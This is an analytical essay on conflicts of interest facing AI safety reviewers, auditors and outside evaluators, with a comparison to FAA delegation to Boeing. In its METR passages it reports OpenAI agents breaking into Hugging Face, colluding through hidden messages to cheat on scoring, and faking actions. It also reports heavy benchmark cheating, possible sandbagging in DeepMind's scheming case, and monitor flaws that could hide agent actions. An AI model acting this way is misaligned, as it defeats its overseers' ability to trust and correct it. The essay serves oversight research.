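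A company can also weaken a safety team by denying it resources. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, complained on leaving in May 2024 that it had been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power. OpenAI then spread the team's work across its research groups. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), companies that do this argue that safety work should happen throughout the company. Critics reply that only a dedicated team gets resources and a seat when managers make decisions. The critics have the better case on independence, because a safety researcher inside a product team takes orders from the people whose product they assess.

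Safety staff can face pressure from colleagues as well as managers. When OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate him. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* found that several people known for their safety concerns, including Leike, appeared not to have signed. Their colleagues could presumably work this out too.

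Stock can discourage a reviewer from criticizing a company even after they leave. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. By refusing he risked nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, which few people could afford to lose. The company backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

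Shares also matter long before anyone quits. In a hypothetical case, a safety reviewer earns $300,000 a year and owns 10,000 shares in their employer, worth $200 each, or $2 million. Investors expect the next model to lift the price to $230. The reviewer finds a weakness that would take three months to fix, but a rival will launch in that time, so the price would reach only $215. The delay would cost the reviewer $15 a share, or $150,000, half a year's salary. If they instead held options to buy the same number of shares at $180, the options would be worth $500,000 after a prompt release and $350,000 after a late one, a loss of 30%.

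The reviewer's stock is also a reason for caution, because a disaster would lower its price. Suppose that releasing the model now carries a 2% chance of an incident that wipes 40% off the shares, and that the fix would remove the risk. The expected loss is 2% of 40% of $2.3 million, or about $18,000. Waiting would raise the expected value of the reviewer's shares only if the chance of an incident exceeded about 16%. These numbers are invented, and investors might reward a careful company or care little about a rival's launch. The calculation also leaves out harm to people who own no shares, whom the review is meant to protect.

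Developers could pay reviewers in cash, or require them to sell their shares. Selling is easier at a listed company, because staff at private companies can usually sell only when the company arranges it. Anthropic was due to start trading on Nasdaq in November 2026, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, while OpenAI has ruled out a listing this year.

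Paying safety staff in cash would still leave their jobs under the employer's control. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) examined OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. At the time, the chief executive appointed its members after consulting the board, nothing in the company's framework protected them from removal, and the board relied on them for information. Caputo's model is the US Federal Reserve, whose leaders serve staggered 14-year terms and whom the president can remove only for cause. Under the proposal, OpenAI's board would ratify appointments, members would have protection from removal, and a fund independent of the company's growth would pay for their work. Caputo concedes that this would slow decisions and cost money. It would also leave the same people measuring the danger, proposing safeguards and judging whether they were enough.

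### An audit team that reports to the board

In internal audit, that last job goes to people who neither built the safeguards nor ran the tests. The profession dates from the 1930s, and listed companies and banks now routinely have internal audit teams. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI developer might build one.

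The internal audit team is led by a chief audit executive, who studies where the company's largest risks are and proposes a plan of audits, usually for the next twelve months, which the board approves. The team is separate from both the safety and product teams, so it would have examined the work of Korbak and his colleagues, among others.

Auditors who report to the board can bypass a manager who dislikes a finding, but they also need protection from that manager. Under the professional standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the board authorises the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive, but it only gives senior management its views on the executive's pay. A developer that wanted its auditors to be independent of the chief executive would also have the board set that pay, and would exclude stock from it.

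Even then, the auditors are only as independent as the board they report to. At OpenAI they could report to the company's board, on which Altman sits, or to the Foundation's safety committee, whose chair does not sit on the company's board. Reporting to the committee would also ease its shortage of staff.

### Four design choices

A developer first has to decide what the team should examine. Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels of audit, which differ in cost and in how long the findings stay useful.

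| Level | What auditors check | Findings go out of date | Cost and disruption | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect real behaviour, and whether filters hold up under attack | Quickly | High; can hold up a release | Theft of the model |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, incident response | More slowly | Medium | How dangerous the model is |
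| Governance | Who decides on releases, whether warnings reach them, whether the company follows its safety framework | Slowest | Low | Whether the controls work in practice |

A developer short of time will be tempted to start with governance audits, which mostly take interviews and documents. Gomez and colleagues warn against stopping there and cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and written incident procedures but left known software vulnerabilities unpatched. Attackers exploited them in 2017. Audits of systems would have been the most useful at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, when the open question was whether anybody was watching the agents during tests.

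Developers can staff an internal audit team with employees, hire an outside firm to do all the work, or employ a chief audit executive and bring in specialists. Employees know the company, can follow up on repairs and do not need to take confidential information outside it. But the people who understand the models best often come from the safety teams, and would have to avoid auditing anything they had recently helped to design. An outside firm can start quickly and brings experience from other industries, but the developer has to share much more information with it, and the firm may also be selling the developer consultancy or software. Companies can change their approach as they grow, as the British bank Monzo did when it went from a fully outsourced team in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024.

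Gomez and colleagues prefer the mixed arrangement because the chief audit executive can keep the most sensitive material while outsiders add skill and credibility. But this can leave the outsiders with much less evidence. In their example, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and relied mainly on the company's answers about a detailed list of assumptions rather than inspecting the sensitive evidence directly. The developer also pays the specialists, so the client-pays problem remains.

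Companies in other industries usually audit high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite a pace of about one major AI release every 110 days, so three models could come out between one annual audit and the next. Quarterly audits would keep up, but each one takes safety staff weeks of interviews and paperwork. Gomez and colleagues would reserve them for the riskiest areas and the period after an incident, and use quick reviews of six to eight weeks for unexpected problems. Continuous automated checks could fill some of the gaps, but they are expensive to set up.

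Access is the hardest of the four choices. Sharing charts and policies carries little risk, and sharing internal reports and system documents carries more. Logs, code and test results are the best evidence but also the most dangerous to leak. A developer can give different auditors different levels of access, let access expire, or have auditors read material in a controlled setting without being able to remove it. Auditors also learn a great deal from interviews, but employees will say less if they believe that colleagues lost their jobs for talking to reviewers, regardless of the protections in the audit charter.

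### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, to which many of the leading developers have committed, comes close to requiring such a team. According to Gomez and colleagues, its eighth commitment requires a company to decide and record who is responsible for assessing how well it identifies, reduces and monitors systemic risks, the Code's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The company may choose how to organise and staff the work, so it could use an in-house team, an outside firm or both.

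Developers have disclosed little about their internal audit arrangements. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' overall governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, so a developer owned by one, such as Google DeepMind, very probably has auditors at its parent company, though they may never look at a dangerous-capability test. Six companies have since promised the White House that they will set up internal safety teams by the end of December 2026. Such a team will do the job of internal audit only if it reports directly to the board rather than to management.

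### Who needs to believe the auditors

Outsiders may still see internal audit as "marking one's own homework", as Gomez and colleagues put it, and Brundage and colleagues share the objection. The developer pays the auditors, and the board may keep their findings private. In a young company still run by its founders, a chief audit executive may find it hard to press an unwelcome finding on directors who owe the founders a great deal. Surveys cited by Gomez and colleagues found that people trust assurance more when it comes from outside.

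Defenders reply that insiders see more, and sooner. Outside evaluators mostly test particular models around the time of release, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face came out of tests on an unreleased model. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. No outside evaluator could have given that warning so early.

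The same episode counts against relying on insiders, because nobody had to act on what they saw. An audit finding would at least have gone to the board, whatever the executives thought of the schedule, and the auditors would have checked later whether the problem was fixed. That is a strong argument for using internal audit to inform directors. It does much less for regulators and the public, who would have to trust the same directors to act. Anthropic's pairing of its own sabotage analysis with METR's review is a better model for them, provided the outside reviewer can see enough of the evidence. Similarly, the audit profession's standards call for an outside assessment of each internal audit team at least every five years, though an AI developer would need one far more often.

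### Protection for reviewers who report problems

American law gives a reviewer some protection, depending on whom they tell. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI explains that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their own company. It does not protect those who go to private groups or the press, and Bullock thinks it probably shouldn't. On that reading, an employee who takes a worry to METR is not protected, even if METR understands it better than any official. An internal audit team would let the same employee tell someone independent of their manager and still be protected.

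California's 2025 AI safety law added whistleblower protections for AI workers, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group that qualifies. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most safety reviewers should therefore qualify, but an engineer elsewhere in the company who finds a safety problem may not.

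The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a broader bill before Congress, would cover current and former employees and contractors nationwide (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). They could report a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, as well as breaches of federal law. Covering such dangers addresses a complaint from 13 current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, who wrote in 2024 that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November.

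A reviewer who is protected from retaliation still has to show why they lost their job. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing. If companies had to give dismissed reviewers specific reasons in writing, a court or a board committee could test those reasons.

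## Outside evaluators who depend on the developer

OpenAI could dismiss Korbak and his colleagues because it employed them. It has no such power over METR, which takes no fees from developers, but METR can study an unreleased model or find out what went wrong inside a company only if the company gives it access. OpenAI gave it access in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated with Redwood Research and described the terms of its access in unusual detail.

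### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI invited the investigators and could have chosen not to. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company also engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and that METR and Redwood assessed the models' behaviour.

On 28 July METR published its proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wanted companies to log cases of agents defying their developers and to open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. The next day it agreed to a narrower investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists seven questions, about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. The list leaves out three topics from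 METR's proposal: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI added a question about whether the test itself had encouraged the agents to misbehave. The question was reasonable, but the answer could shift some blame from the model to the test.

OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the unauthorised messages its agents had been leaving each other in training since May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigation also left out OpenAI's safeguards, its response and its planned repairs. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, was quoted in The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* complaining that the investigators had covered a small part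 of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". Redwood had taken part, so depending on OpenAI for access did not stop him from criticising the investigation's scope.

### Six days with the logs

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. OpenAI first offered them two days. They could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices, and they stayed until ten at night.

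The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of what one agent did and thought, and OpenAI soon added about 200 more. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators needed to know how much was missing. They took a random sample of the messages that agents had sent each other and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three to an agent in their set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the investigators had seen roughly 30% of the activity.

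The investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August. OpenAI replied that collecting it would take too long and invited them back to work with the data they had. After the investigators wrote in their second draft that they might be missing important events, OpenAI assembled about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, and invited them back. This time they could match 99 of 100 sampled messages to agents in the set. Cotra later said in a New York Times article, reprinted in The Indian Express, that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days.

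OpenAI deserves credit for reopening the question. It had also agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. This probably helped, because a company has a reason to supply evidence if it knows the report will list what is missing. But if OpenAI had stopped after the first visit, the investigators could not have required a second.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test would be scored so that they could cheat. Agents faked actions in about 7% of the transcripts, all in small experiments.

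METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk called the model's analysis "very credulous" because it tended to accept the rogue agents' own view of what they were doing, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied. Evaluators who can read the evidence only on the developer's premises will usually have to read it with the developer's tools.

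### Who could change the report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report to the company, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

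METR writes in a footnote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. It says these considerations affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, and nothing suggests that they are wrong. Accountants would still call this a self-interest threat, and readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been more critical.

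OpenAI published its own 38-page account on the same day, 26 August. It covered the full two months in less depth, and METR had neither seen it in advance nor checked its claims. A reader who heard that independent experts had investigated the incident could easily assume they had confirmed both documents.

### Dependence without a fee

METR had accepted tighter terms two months earlier, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary (METR, 2026). The two sides had an informal understanding that the team would look only for confidential material, and METR made no changes to its conclusions. OpenAI could still legally have blocked any conclusion that rested on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight that the public could rely on.

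The evaluation also shows how much a tester can depend on the developer for evidence. METR tried to estimate the longest software task, measured by how long a person would take, that the model could finish in half its attempts. The model cheated so often that the result depended on how METR counted the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if attempts with cheating counted as failures, 71 if they were discarded, and more than 270 if they counted as successes. METR published all three figures but did not consider any of them reliable. It concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI that improves itself, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

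METR defends such terms by arguing that developers will share sensitive details only if they can stop those details from spreading. It also wants to try out methods before they become formal oversight. Both are good reasons to sign a confidentiality agreement, but neither requires giving the developer legal power to block conclusions about risk. METR got better terms for its Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models in early 2026. The companies could approve or refuse disclosure of their non-public evidence but had no editorial control, according to the summary in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

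Working with four developers makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them. A company that shut METR out while its rivals let it in would have to explain why. But working with several developers can also put the evaluator under pressure from all of them at once, since Google and Meta can read how METR treated OpenAI and use that to decide what to show it next time.

Some of these relationships are now close. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of risk reports that Anthropic had written about itself. It also tested a new Claude model and ran test attacks on the company's monitoring system. A reviewer who returns this often learns where to look, but the familiarity threat also grows.

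### Who refuses developers' money

The main evaluators have different policies on payment. METR gets its money from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. Its donors include The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, several foundations and Britain's AI Security Institute. It will not accept money from AI companies, or donations made by or at the direction of employees of the leading ones. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

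Beth Barnes, METR's founder, links this policy to trust, because part of METR's job is to judge the developers' arguments that their models are safe. She also says the policy is expensive because those arguments are increasingly technical, so METR has to hire people the developers also want and pay them accordingly.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and hidden goals, asks developers to pay a fair market price. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) presents market pricing as the way to build an evaluation industry like larger, established ones. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in its evaluation. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it would become a public benefit corporation.

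Apollo's rules prevent it from being paid for a good result, but it can still hope for another contract. METR does not have that incentive, but it accepts computing credits from developers and uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. The credits for the Hugging Face investigation were worth less than 1% of what METR had just raised, so it could have paid for the computing itself, but donations could not have bought it the logs.

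An evaluator that refuses fees doesn't depend on the developer for income, but the developer is still its only source of evidence. Apollo depends on developers for both income and evidence.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, falls between these two positions. It is funded mainly by donations but also does paid work for developers, and one such contract caused a scandal because few people knew about it.

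In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch disclosed this only on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with under 2% for earlier models. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known of its role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have bargained harder. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material and that Epoch was holding back some problems as a check.

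Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems. If Epoch had disclosed the funding and the access in November, readers could have discounted the o3 score accordingly. The late disclosure cast doubt on both the score and Epoch, whose test may have been good.

Epoch AI now promises to disclose any industry sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to data. Its public list includes OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath, a 2026 audit, also for OpenAI, of the benchmark's data, and work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. The list may omit contracts worth less than $30,000. Before taking a client, Epoch also asks whether it will have full editorial control over what it publishes.

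### Reviewing Google DeepMind from outside

Reviewers can avoid negotiating for access by working from what a developer has already published. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes one such review. In the safety case, published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers from an AI governance taskforce, a London university and the nonprofit SaferAI each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft near the end.

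DeepMind reasoned that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do severe harm, and it used tests to argue that Gemini lacked them. The reviewers first objected that DeepMind had not defined severe harm. They had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths from a single incident. DeepMind had also limited its argument to "internal deployment" without explaining whether that meant its own staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on a release or had written it as research.

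Their most interesting objection concerned stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. In both cases, ordinary checks failed to stop a change that nobody had tried to hide. These failures undermine DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, and a hostile change could look just like a careless one. But they were accidents, so they do not show that a scheming model could get away with sabotage.

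The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. It had also named weaknesses in its own argument without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why that risk was acceptable.

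Some of this criticism is harsh for what may have been a research paper, since the reviewers applied the standard for a release decision. They also faulted DeepMind for departing from a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped to develop. That is an interest too, though a mild one, and readers can allow for it because the method is public.

One recommendation is that reviewers list the ways a system could cause harm before reading the developer's list, so that the developer's view does not shape theirs. Each reviewer should form an opinion alone before the group discussion. Developers should state which decision a safety case supports, describe the system and its surroundings, and identify the parts of the argument they trust least. If evidence must stay secret, they should disclose that it exists, explain what it contributes to the argument and, if possible, show it to trusted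 reviewers under controlled conditions.

That last recommendation comes from the project's main limitation, which was that the reviewers could not check the facts behind the argument. DeepMind may well have a proper hazard analysis in its files, but the reviewers had no way to find out. They were free to criticize the argument, but they worried that criticism might discourage developers from publishing safety cases, so they took care to be constructive. METR had a similar worry about losing future invitations, although Barrett and colleagues had no access to lose.

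### Donors, old colleagues and shares

Evaluators can also have indirect financial ties to developers through their donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences support both METR and Epoch. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and a co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same round, as did Dustin Moskovitz, the main backer of Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving has given Epoch about $48 million since 2022, roughly 95% of the donations for which Epoch publishes amounts.

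These donors may have wanted only good research, and they may since have sold or given away their shares. Still, a rival of Anthropic could reasonably ask whether evaluators these donors fund would judge Anthropic as strictly as OpenAI. METR's published rule on donations does not resolve this concern, because it bars even small gifts from a developer's employees but does not cover its investors, who could give millions.

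Apollo's recusal rule has a similar gap. It applies to staff with a financial interest in the company under evaluation, so under the published wording a tester with Anthropic shares could evaluate OpenAI. An unfavourable finding about a competitor might raise the value of those shares. Epoch itself invests part of its funds in AI and chip companies, reasoning that the gains would give it more to spend if AI becomes very important. It discloses this, but the policy gives it a modest financial stake in the AI progress it measures.

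Personal ties are harder to list. Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. METR began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Christiano now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Greenblatt came to the Hugging Face investigation from Redwood and has since joined METR's staff, so METR and Redwood were less separate than their two names on the report suggest.

Evaluators can easily disclose such overlaps, whereas banning them would be impractical in a small field. METR promises to disclose in the affected assessment any conflict it cannot remove. This is better than relying on readers to know who used to work with whom.

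### The charge of a shared ideology

Some critics worry more about evaluators' beliefs than their money. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, has spoken of a "doomer industrial complex", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in February 2025. Sacks's phrase refers to the wider movement that warns about AI, but critics could easily apply it to evaluators. METR warns in its mission statement that humanity could lose control of AI systems, and a group founded on that fear might be too quick to confirm it.

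METR responds to doubts about its impartiality by pointing to its conflict-of-interest policy and saying that accurate assessments are its highest priority. Epoch goes further, describing its staff as split on whether advancing AI will be good for the world and neither lobbying nor recommending policies. Apollo makes policy proposals but commits to basing them on its evidence. These commitments are general, and anyone who distrusts the evaluators will distrust the commitments too.

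The evaluators' findings are better evidence that they are not set on raising the alarm. In June METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol probably could not automate AI research, and it called it reassuring that OpenAI had spotted the model's misbehaviour. An evaluator determined to raise the alarm could have led with the 270-hour figure instead.

The critics have a stronger point about what evaluators look for. DeepMind cited a 2022 essay by Cotra as part of the expert consensus behind its safety case, and Cotra later investigated OpenAI for METR. Developers and evaluators have read the same few writers, and both may miss what those writers left out. Barrett and colleagues, who included specialists in the safety of other industries, warned that ordinary unreliability, a more mundane problem than scheming, could cause severe harm. Excluding people who worry about AI would lose most of the expertise,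 so a panel would do better to add safety engineers from other industries.

The administration has also changed its position. By October 2026 it was promoting outside evaluation as a way to advance AI safely without slowing it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for independent evaluators inside the leading AI companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). The companies had already tried this, beginning with METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each placed a researcher inside OpenAI to attack its system for monitoring agents. Both worked under escort, on OpenAI's devices, with access to internal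 code, documents and some of the technical staff. They found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

That stay overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation. For almost two weeks METR was negotiating over a critical report while one of its researchers worked inside OpenAI by permission. The terms of METR's work in 2026 varied a good deal:

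| Work | What METR could examine | Control over what METR published |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, four developers | Internal models with their written reasoning; non-public evidence | Each developer approved the use of its own non-public evidence |
| Three weeks inside Anthropic | Part of the monitoring system | Anthropic got the full report; some METR staff got a redacted one; more findings came out in May |
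| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | The model, over the internet, including a version without its usual restrictions | OpenAI had to approve the text, and METR could say so |
| Hugging Face investigation | About 1,300 transcripts, on site | OpenAI could redact, and METR could tell readers whether the redactions mattered |
| Three weeks inside OpenAI | Code, documents and some staff | OpenAI could redact, and METR could not independently disclose the redactions |

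METR's deepest review of OpenAI also gave it the least freedom to tell readers what was missing. METR and Redwood expect more openness in future. In the Anthropic exercise, METR staff outside the company saw only a redacted report, so they could not fully check the work of the researcher who had been inside (METR, 2026). This kind of restriction would make it hard for an employer to notice if an embedded evaluator grew too friendly with the developer's staff.

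Little is public about placements since September beyond OpenAI's November agreements with four outside groups and Anthropic's October guidance to its staff. As of 5 November, METR's publication list included no report on a placement at either company that began after August. Developers fear that embedded evaluators will take secrets to rivals, and an evaluator who later joins another developer could do so. An evaluator who hopes to be hired by the host has a reason to judge it leniently. A cooling-off period would address both problems, but it would shrink an already small pool of recruits.

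## Reviewers who work inside the plant: aircraft certification and nuclear inspection

AI developers began letting outside evaluators work in their offices only in 2026, but aviation and nuclear power have had reviewers inside companies for decades. In the United States, the two industries differ in who employs these reviewers. In aircraft certification, the manufacturer's own employees act for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), while the nuclear regulator stations its own inspectors at the plant.

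### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA must approve the design of a new airliner before it can carry passengers, and each finished aircraft also needs its own certificate. The agency cannot examine all of this work itself. According to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX And 787 Jets Safe*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, it has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. Congress has allowed delegation since the 1920s. The current program, Organization Designation Authorization, dates from 2005, and Boeing has been part of it since 2009.

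Suppose Boeing wants approval for a new flight-control system. It gives the FAA a plan that lists the safety rules the system must meet and explains how Boeing will show compliance. The FAA decides which items to delegate and which its own engineers will check, and it is supposed to keep anything new or critical to safety. For a delegated item, Boeing's design engineers run the tests and write up the evidence. Another Boeing employee, called a unit member, then judges whether the evidence satisfies the rule, and that judgement counts as the FAA's own. The FAA reviews the unit members' work according to risk and issues a type certificate, which approves the design. Once production starts, other unit members check each finished aircraft against the approved design and issue its airworthiness certificate.

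An expert panel explained in the FAA's 2024 report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, that a unit member who makes such a judgement is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. But Boeing supervises the unit members and pays their salaries and benefits.

Before 2005 the manufacturer had less control, because the FAA appointed individual engineers at manufacturers and kept in regular contact with them. Under the new scheme, Boeing appointed its own unit members with little FAA involvement, and its managers stood between them and the agency to limit the number of questions the agency had to answer. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) quotes a former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems. Under the old one, he said, engineers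 knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and "that check is no longer there."

### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a more fuel-efficient version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and false readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

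In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA at first had its own engineers review the safety documents on MCAS, then delegated those to Boeing too. Its office for overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, to oversee some 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf.

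Several unit members knew things about the MAX that the FAA did not. In 2013 one of them approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because Boeing feared that presenting it as new would mean more certification work and pilot training. In 2016 another asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing decided that this broke no requirement and made minor adjustments. The most serious case was a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault and found the result "catastrophic". Several unit members knew of the test, but none told the FAA.

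No rule required the unit members to report their concerns to the FAA. They raised some of them inside Boeing, where colleagues explained them away, and the managers between them and the FAA made it harder to take concerns further. A unit member who judged only whether the evidence met the rule could have done the job correctly without the FAA learning of the danger.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Boeing and the FAA have both maintained that the certification complied with the rules. But an international team of aviation regulators, commissioned by the FAA, also found that the agency had delegated too much and that there were signs of undue pressure on unit members. It is less clear that the FAA would have caught the fault if it had employed the reviewers, because senior FAA managers sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, including over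 the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. An FAA engineer who objected to MCAS might also have been overruled, though the objection would at least have been in the regulator's files.

### What the unit members said about pressure

In November 2016, as the MAX neared approval, Boeing surveyed its unit members. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of the more than 520 members who replied, 39% had experienced what they saw as potential undue pressure, and 80% of that group, about 160 people, had experienced it more than once. About 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents said the pressure came from workload, schedules and their double role as company experts and FAA representatives.

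Only about a third of the unit's members seem to have replied, and those with a complaint may have been more likely to answer. People who felt pressure did not necessarily give in to it. Still, Boeing had the results four months before the MAX was approved. Dennis Muilenburg, then its chief executive, told Congress in 2019 that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. The survey also found that 29% feared what would happen if they reported it.

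The double role was also a problem outside Boeing. The Senate Commerce Committee described a Mr Kucera, who tested engines at General Electric for the FAA and also had to prepare the same engines to pass. This was a clear self-review threat.

This kind of pressure continued after the crashes. The FAA interviewed Boeing unit members between May and July 2021, and 35% of them raised concerns about conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to Aviacionaldia (2021). The FAA told Boeing that the company's culture appeared to hamper open communication between unit members and the agency. Boeing replied that it was continuously improving how it protected their independence (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

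### The 2020 law and the expert panel

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each new unit member chosen from January 2022 onwards, and to answer within 30 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Approval of Organization Designation Authorization Unit Members*. Boeing still picks the candidates and pays them. The FAA can now refuse a poor choice, but it cannot easily spot a competent engineer who will avoid conflict with the company.

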